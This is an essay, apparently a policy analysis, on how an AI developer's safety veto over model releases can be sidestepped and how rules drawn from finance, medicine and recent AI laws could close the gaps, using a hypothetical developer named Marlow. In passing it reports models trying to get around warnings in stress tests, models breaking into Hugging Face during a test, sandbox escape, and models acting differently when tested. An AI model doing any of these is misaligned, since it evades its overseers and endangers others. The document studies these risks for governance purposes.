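OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol one day after confirming the hold on GPT-6.1 Astra. *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* describes the new model as an upgrade to GPT-6 Sol, though the shared version number makes it look like a smaller copy of the shelved model. The "near-Astra intelligence" in the announcement refers to GPT-6 Astra, which customers could already use. None of this shows that GPT-6.1 Sol shares a base model with GPT-6.1 Astra or learned from its outputs.

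OpenAI also published safety results for the new model, some of which appear in Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s new GPT-6.1 Sol gets surprisingly close to Astra*.

| Test | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Failures in a computer-use safety stress test | 17.4% | 4.3% | 2.4% |
| Attempts to get around a warning | 64.4% | 23.5% | 17.4% |

GPT-6.1 Sol tried to get around a warning in almost a quarter of OpenAI's tests, which the company designed to be difficult. It did much better than the model it replaced and somewhat worse than GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI was at least testing for the kind of behaviour that led it to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra.

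The sequence of events alone does not show that OpenAI avoided its own hold. A developer can reject one model and release another the next day because the second one passed. Showing avoidance would require evidence that OpenAI had put the shelved model, or something very close to it, on sale under another name without retesting it.

A model's name and family relationships are poor guides to its behaviour. OpenAI built GPT-5.6-Cyber on GPT-5.6 Sol, but a reviewer who had cleared Sol would have learned almost nothing about how often GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses.

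OpenAI's *Safety* page lists the system card for GPT-6.1 Terra, dated 26 October, as an addendum to the card for GPT-6 Astra. An addendum saves work when two models are very similar, but readers cannot judge whether the earlier tests still apply unless it explains what has changed.

The nearest medical precedent is compounded semaglutide with an added vitamin. Like the pharmacies that sell it, a developer that retrains a rejected model could be asked whether the change makes a real difference. But the FDA doesn't review compounded drugs for safety before pharmacies sell them, whereas OpenAI tested GPT-6.1 Sol and published results.

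## Carrying the countermeasures over to an AI veto

Regulators closed some gaps in finance and medicine by widening what a rule covered, and others by changing who had to sign, report or pay. Most of these measures have an equivalent for AI, but several worked only under conditions that an AI developer may not meet. A hypothetical case helps show what each measure would do.

### One refusal and five proposals

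A developer called Marlow has trained a model, M5, using 3 × 10²⁶ computing operations at a cost of $225 million. Marlow's safety committee can veto "public release of the model". The committee has each new model attempt 100 simulated attacks on company networks, with its safeguards on, and refuses any model that completes more than 20. M5 completes 62, so the committee refuses it. Within a month, management returns with five proposals:

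1. Release M5 Mini, a smaller model that learned from M5's outputs. Training it took 4 × 10²⁵ operations and $30 million, and it completes 48 of the 100 attacks.
2. Let Harbour, an affiliate abroad, launch M5. Marlow owns 45 per cent of Harbour, runs its servers and would take 70 per cent of the revenue.
3. Offer M5 to 200 selected customers. These are large companies with an average of 500 users each, so about 100,000 people would have access.
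4. Give M5 to all 3,000 Marlow employees and run 20,000 copies of it as agents, with access to the internet and the company's source code.
5. Let 12 teams that maintain widely used software search it for flaws with M5 for 90 days. At most 90 named people would have access, through Marlow's servers.

Under the veto as written, all five go ahead. M5 Mini is a different model from the one the committee refused. Marlow's committee has no authority over Harbour, and sending Harbour a copy of M5 isn't a public release. Neither the 200 customers nor the employees count as the public. The software teams get access too, but the committee never sees the proposal, so it can't require the 90-day limit or any other condition.

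### Which companies and models the veto covers

American accountants eventually put bank conduits back on banks' books by asking who directed an entity and who stood to bear significant losses. The CFTC's 2016 margin rule similarly depended on which affiliates a parent had to include in its accounts. An AI veto could cover any launch that the developer controls and from which it takes a significant share of the gains or losses. Harbour's launch would then need the committee's approval because Marlow runs the servers and takes most of the revenue, even though Marlow owns slightly less than half the shares.

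The accounting test worked because a bank could escape it only by giving up real control or real risk, and because bank regulators adopted the same boundary. The first reason applies poorly to AI. When a bank sold a mortgage outright, most of the risk left the bank, which served the purpose of the rule. If Marlow sold M5 outright, the sale would not make hospitals any safer from an attack that used it. The committee therefore also needs a veto over any transfer of M5's weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine how a model behaves) to anyone, and it has to use that veto before the transfer. In the reported GPT-4 test in India, the joint safety board apparently couldn't stop a partner that already had the model.

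The veto should also cover models derived from M5, including those that only imitate its outputs, but each should be tested rather than automatically refused. M5 Mini fails with 48 completed attacks, but if Marlow retrained it and the score fell to 15, the committee could approve it. This works only if reviewers can see where a model came from. Just as the FDA had to compare many prescriptions to challenge copied weight-loss drugs, Marlow's committee would need training records that show which model produced the training data.

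A numerical trigger makes the committee's work manageable. Marlow might send it every model that takes more than 10²⁵ operations to train, which engineers can calculate in advance. But banks got around the single threshold in the first accounting reform by selling expected loss notes, so falling below the threshold should never exempt a model from review. The committee could add a substance test covering any model that gives users much the same dangerous ability as a refused one, however little computing its training took.

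Developers lose some certainty under a test like this. An engineer whose small model has a worrying evaluation result may not know whether the model needs a review. The committee could answer such questions in writing within five days, and the engineer could rely on the answer as long as the facts she gave were true.

### Exceptions and approved uses

An exception to an AI veto could be modeled on expanded access to unapproved drugs, with conditions on who qualifies, how many people take part, what the company reports and when access ends. The FDA answered expanded access requests quickly, so doctors had little reason to avoid the process. But in 2020, so many COVID-19 patients in total received convalescent plasma this way that trials probably became harder to complete.

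An AI exception therefore needs a cap on total users as well as on each request. Suppose Marlow's committee allows 150 people in all to use refused models at any time. Without that limit, management could get back to 200 customers by filing 17 requests for 12 teams each.

A customer's need and consent aren't enough to qualify for access, because most of the risk falls on other people. The 12 teams can show that they maintain the software they want to examine and that many people depend on it, while the 200 customers can show only that they signed a contract. The teams would report serious incidents within 24 hours, and their access would end on day 90 unless the committee voted to renew it.

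Approving M5 for only one use raises the same problem as off-label prescribing. The registry for the acne drug isotretinoin couldn't control what patients did at home, but Marlow can do better while M5 stays on Marlow's servers. It can connect the model only to test copies of the software each team maintains and block every other address. A contract in which customers promise to use M5 only for defence would be much weaker, but Marlow would have little else to rely on if it let a team download the weights.

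### Signatures, reports and carve-outs

After Enron collapsed, Congress required chief executives and finance chiefs to certify their companies' accounts personally, and made knowingly false certification punishable by prison. At Marlow, the head of research could certify each model's origins, computing use and test results. The chief executive could certify that no department, affiliate or partner was using a refused model without an exception.

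California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), which the legislature passed but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, had a similar requirement. Each year, the chief technology officer or someone more senior would have signed a statement of compliance describing the materials they had reviewed, which would have made it harder to claim ignorance later. A signature does little unless records exist to contradict a false statement and the signer is personally penalized for making one, whereas shareholders paid most of the cost of the off-label settlements.

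The engineers who run Harbour's servers would probably know about a secret launch before the committee did. Rewards seem to encourage such employees to come forward, but the Neurontin case took nearly eight years, and a model could spread around the world in an afternoon. Rewards would help an AI veto only if someone had the authority to investigate and stop a launch within hours or days.

A whistleblower's reward also depends on the size of the penalty. At the False Claims Act's usual 15 to 25 per cent, a $1 million penalty would bring $150,000 to $250,000, which might not tempt a senior AI engineer who stood to lose her job and her shares. SB 1047 set no reward, but it allowed a first penalty of up to 10 per cent of the cost of a model's training computation where a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. For M5 the maximum would be $22.5 million, and the whistleblower's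 share at the same percentages would be about $3.4 million to $5.6 million.

The last measure is to bar anyone but the committee from granting exemptions. Bank regulators weakened the first conduit reform with an exemption of this kind. At Marlow, a product manager or an affiliate's board shouldn't be able to exempt a model. The company's main board might keep the power to overrule the committee, but only through a recorded vote with published reasons.

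### The five proposals under the fuller design

| Proposal | Veto on "public release" | Fuller design | Main reason under the fuller design |
|---|---|---|---|
| M5 Mini | Goes ahead | Refused | It completes 48 attacks, and the limit is 20 |
| Launch by Harbour | Goes ahead | Refused | Marlow runs the servers and takes 70 per cent of revenue |
| 200 customers | Goes ahead | Refused | About 100,000 users and no end date |
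| Wide internal use | Goes ahead | Refused | 20,000 agents with internet access |
| 12 software teams | Goes ahead without conditions | Approved for 90 days | 90 named users and one enforceable purpose |

The refusal of internal use is the hardest to defend, because Marlow has to run M5 to find out what is wrong with it. The committee would let perhaps 40 researchers keep testing it in a sandbox under a written plan. The committee would have to check that any work called "testing" really is testing, since the makers of thalidomide supplied the drug to thousands of patients by calling their doctors investigators. Testing also needs its own safeguards, because OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test.

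Reasonable committees could disagree about whether to give the 12 teams access to M5. The model is more than three times over the limit, and a criminal might steal a team member's account. But through that account, M5 could reach only test copies of a few programs, and the flaws the teams repair could otherwise expose millions of people. If M5 had already escaped from a sandbox, the committee would have good reason to refuse this proposal as well.

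### What the laws of late 2026 cover

According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, American state bills on the most advanced models are converging on a requirement to write and publish safety frameworks. The two most important state laws follow this pattern and don't require permission before a release, but their definitions show which of Marlow's proposals would come to an official's attention.

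*California SB 53* (2025) has applied since January 2026. It defines "deploying" a model as making it "available to a third party", so the 200 customers count even though they aren't the public. Marlow could go ahead once it had published a report on M5 summarising its risk assessments. The definition excludes access whose "primary purpose" is developing or evaluating the model. Marlow could try calling its customers evaluators, but a court could look at what they did with M5.

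SB 53 doesn't count internal use as deployment, but it does require a large developer's framework to describe how the company reviews risks before using a model "extensively internally". The company must also send the state a summary of its internal-use assessments, normally every three months, so Marlow's 20,000 agents could run for weeks before an official read anything about them.

SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the total includes any further training that a developer applies to an earlier model. The count for a retrained copy of M5 would therefore start at M5's 3 × 10²⁶. M5 Mini was trained from scratch using M5's outputs, so it probably counts as a new model with 4 × 10²⁵ operations and falls outside the law. Yet it completes more than three-quarters as many attacks as M5.

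SB 53 deals with affiliates mainly by adding their revenue to the developer's when deciding whether the developer exceeds $500 million a year and so counts as large. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* suggests that affiliates might include major investors, which would stop a small company with rich owners from escaping the duties of a large one. But the law doesn't define "third party", so it's unclear whether handing M5 to Harbour would count as Marlow deploying it.

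SB 53 gives a company's own veto some legal force, because the state can fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its own framework. That is less than a day's revenue for even the smallest company in that class. A company can also change its framework, and then has up to 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. In theory, Marlow could remove the committee's veto on Monday and launch M5 on Tuesday, as long as it published the report on M5 by then.

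New York went much further at first. Its governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and an amendment that replaced most of it in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The original text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2025), defined "deploy" to include a developer's own use of a model, except for purposes such as training and evaluation. It covered smaller models that had learned from a larger one's outputs and gained similar abilities, if the computing cost exceeded $5 million. It also banned any deployment that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation.

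None of this remains in the New York State Legislature's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that the Act now uses the same computing and revenue thresholds as SB 53. Like California, it also requires quarterly summaries of internal risks, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). New York still allows higher fines for repeat violations, up to $3 million, and requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

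A large developer in New York must also file a statement naming its owners, which for a private company means anyone with at least 5 per cent. An official could learn from this statement who owns Marlow, but not that Marlow owns 45 per cent of Harbour. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) contrasts this registration scheme with SB 53's new whistleblower protection. That protection covers employees responsible for assessing or managing safety risks, so an engineer who only runs Harbour's servers might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

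The two laws also define incidents narrowly. They count loss of control of a model only if it causes death or bodily injury, so an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face might not qualify on that ground. Deceiving the developer to escape its monitoring can count separately. A federal bill, *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan), lists loss of control without requiring an injury.

SB 1047 would have covered more of Marlow's proposals than SB 53 does. It would have banned a developer from using a model for anything beyond training, evaluation or legal compliance if that use created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, so it would have covered the 20,000 agents. It would also have applied to modified copies of a model, though M5 Mini isn't obviously a "copy" of M5.

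The bill also required courts to "disregard corporate formalities" and make affiliated companies jointly liable if the companies had purposely and unreasonably arranged their structure to limit or avoid liability. The structure also had to frustrate the recovery of penalties or damages or a court's attempt to issue an order. Suppose M5 causes $400 million of damage and Marlow has left the responsible affiliate with $5 million. If emails show that Marlow did this to avoid liability, the clause applies. If the affiliate has $1 billion and can obey a court order, the clause doesn't apply, even if Marlow had the same motive. The clause would mainly have helped after something had gone wrong, and it didn't require a review of an affiliate's launch.

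The European Union's AI Act sets a lower threshold, presuming that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. M5 Mini would therefore face the Act's strictest duties for general-purpose models if Marlow offered it in the Union. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a company modifying another's model takes on a provider's duties only in "exceptional circumstances", when the change uses more than a third of the original training computation. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) describes this figure as indicative and adds that it doesn't apply to the original developer, whose later changes count as part of the same model's lifecycle.

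For M5, a third of the original computation is 10²⁶ operations. A customer who stripped out M5's safeguards with a thousandth of that would normally not become a provider, however dangerous the result. A company that crosses the one-third threshold with a systemic-risk model must meet all the duties for such models, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. The underlying concern, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*, is a significant change in a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. That is a sensible substance test, but the amount of computation is a poor measure of such a change.

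The Act's preamble excludes models that a developer uses only for internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. If Marlow's agents write the code for its commercial products, lawyers could argue either way about whether the exclusion applies. The European Commission can order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, but it doesn't approve models before release.

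| Law | M5 Mini | 200 customers | Wide internal use | Ban on unreasonably risky use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Covered | Covered | Depends on the purpose | No general ban, but the Commission can intervene |
| SB 53 and amended RAISE Act | Probably not covered | Covered | Review and regular summaries | No |
| Original RAISE Act | Probably covered | Covered | Covered | Yes |
| SB 1047, never in force | Probably not covered | Covered | Covered | Yes |

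### Where drug approval is a poor guide

An outside body with a veto over AI releases would look most like the FDA. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) asks how well that model fits. It defines approval regulation as a system in which a regulator requires tests and uses the results to decide whether a company can go ahead. In medicine, regulators can usually identify the product and its maker, measure the main risks and find out when someone is selling an unapproved drug.

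An AI product is harder to define than a drug. The FDA can combine reports from thousands of patients because they all took the same molecule. Fine-tuning and the surrounding software can both change how a model behaves, so an accident with one customer's version of M5 may reveal little about another's. Carpenter and Ezell also point out that companies using a model they didn't build may know too little about it to test it properly.

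AI regulators also lack an agreed measure of danger. Drug reviewers know to look for liver damage and have long experience estimating how likely it is. Bank supervisors disagree about capital ratios but share a common unit. Marlow's limit of 20 attacks in 100 is a precise number, but nobody knows how many real break-ins a model scoring 20 would make possible. Carpenter and Ezell compare AI red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour, to the financial stress tests before 2008, which didn't include a severe enough fall in house prices. They also warn that training might lead advanced models to behave well during tests and differently afterwards.

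Unlike a failed drug, which can sit on a shelf without hurting anyone, a refused model is still useful to its developer and worth stealing. If a thief copies M5's weights, he can make more copies, and neither Marlow nor a regulator could be sure of getting them all back, so a recall order works only while the developer still controls every copy. The committee's refusal should therefore include rules on who can access the weights and how Marlow stores them, and the first transfer of the weights needs as much scrutiny as the first sale.

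Marlow can also rewrite the rules of its own veto, while a drug company can't rewrite the FDA's. The rules could require a 60-day wait before any change takes effect and prevent changes from ever applying to a model the committee has already refused. Management could repeal those provisions too, unless Marlow had put them in an agreement with an outside party, such as a state attorney general.

An outside reviewer would also benefit from dealing with the same developers repeatedly. Carpenter and Ezell note that a drug company has a strong reason to behave well in front of the FDA because it will be back with its next product. AI developers release new models even more often. A committee whose members depend on management for their jobs can't count on the same respect.

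The FDA doesn't enforce its rules alone. Doctors have professional standards, and insurers usually won't pay for an unapproved product. Even with this help, enforcement in medicine is patchy. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to do further research. American agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and Carpenter and Ezell found no similar degree of oversight for AI developers.

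Reviewers of AI models have some advantages that drug regulators lack. Training a model like M5 takes a huge data centre, so the companies that supply the computing can often see that something large is under way. Marlow can also log every request to M5 while it hosts the model, though not requests to a copy that a user has downloaded. With these logs, a reviewer could check the same day whether a software team was examining its own program or somebody else's. The reviewer would need direct access to the logs, because otherwise Marlow would choose what to show, and users' privacy would need protection.

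Carpenter and Ezell conclude that the conditions for effective approval regulation of AI may not exist yet, though they think governments could develop them. American drug law began in 1906 without a veto over new medicines, and Congress didn't require review before sale until decades later. Carpenter and Ezell also describe how Europe, which once had weaker drug standards, moved towards the American ones, so competition between countries doesn't always weaken rules. But drug regulators learned partly from disasters, and Carpenter and Ezell recognise that the worst AI accidents might be hard to recover from.

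### The cost of a wide veto

A veto that covers affiliates, derivatives and internal use will also slow down harmless work. In finance, the banks affected by the 2010 accounting reform cut small-business lending by an estimated 13 per cent, and in medicine, dying patients can't always wait for a trial. There seems to be no comparable estimate for AI reviews, but a security team that waits three months for a model may be exposed during that time to attackers who use another one.

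Much of the delay comes from treating every change alike. Suppose Marlow produces 40 new model versions a year and a full review takes 30 days of testing. Reviewing them all fully would take 1,200 days. If 36 of them are minor updates to approved models and need only a two-day check, the total falls to 192 days.

Short checks also create a loophole, because small changes can add up. An approved model might complete 10 attacks, and ten minor updates might each add two more. No single change looks alarming, but the last version completes 30, well over the limit. The committee should therefore compare each update with the last fully reviewed version, not the one just before it.

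Marlow could also start testing earlier. Carpenter and Ezell observe that the main burden of approval regulation is the experiments that come before the regulator's decision, so a faster vote would do little to reduce it. If the committee agreed on its tests while M5 was still in training, engineers could run many of them on unfinished versions and repeat only the important ones at the end.

Deadlines would also help, as long as a missed deadline didn't count as approval. Otherwise the committee would be in Frances Kelsey's position with thalidomide, when only repeated objections kept the drug off sale. Marlow's committee might have 30 days to decide on a model and five days to answer a request like the one from the 12 software teams. If it often ran late, the board could hire more testers.
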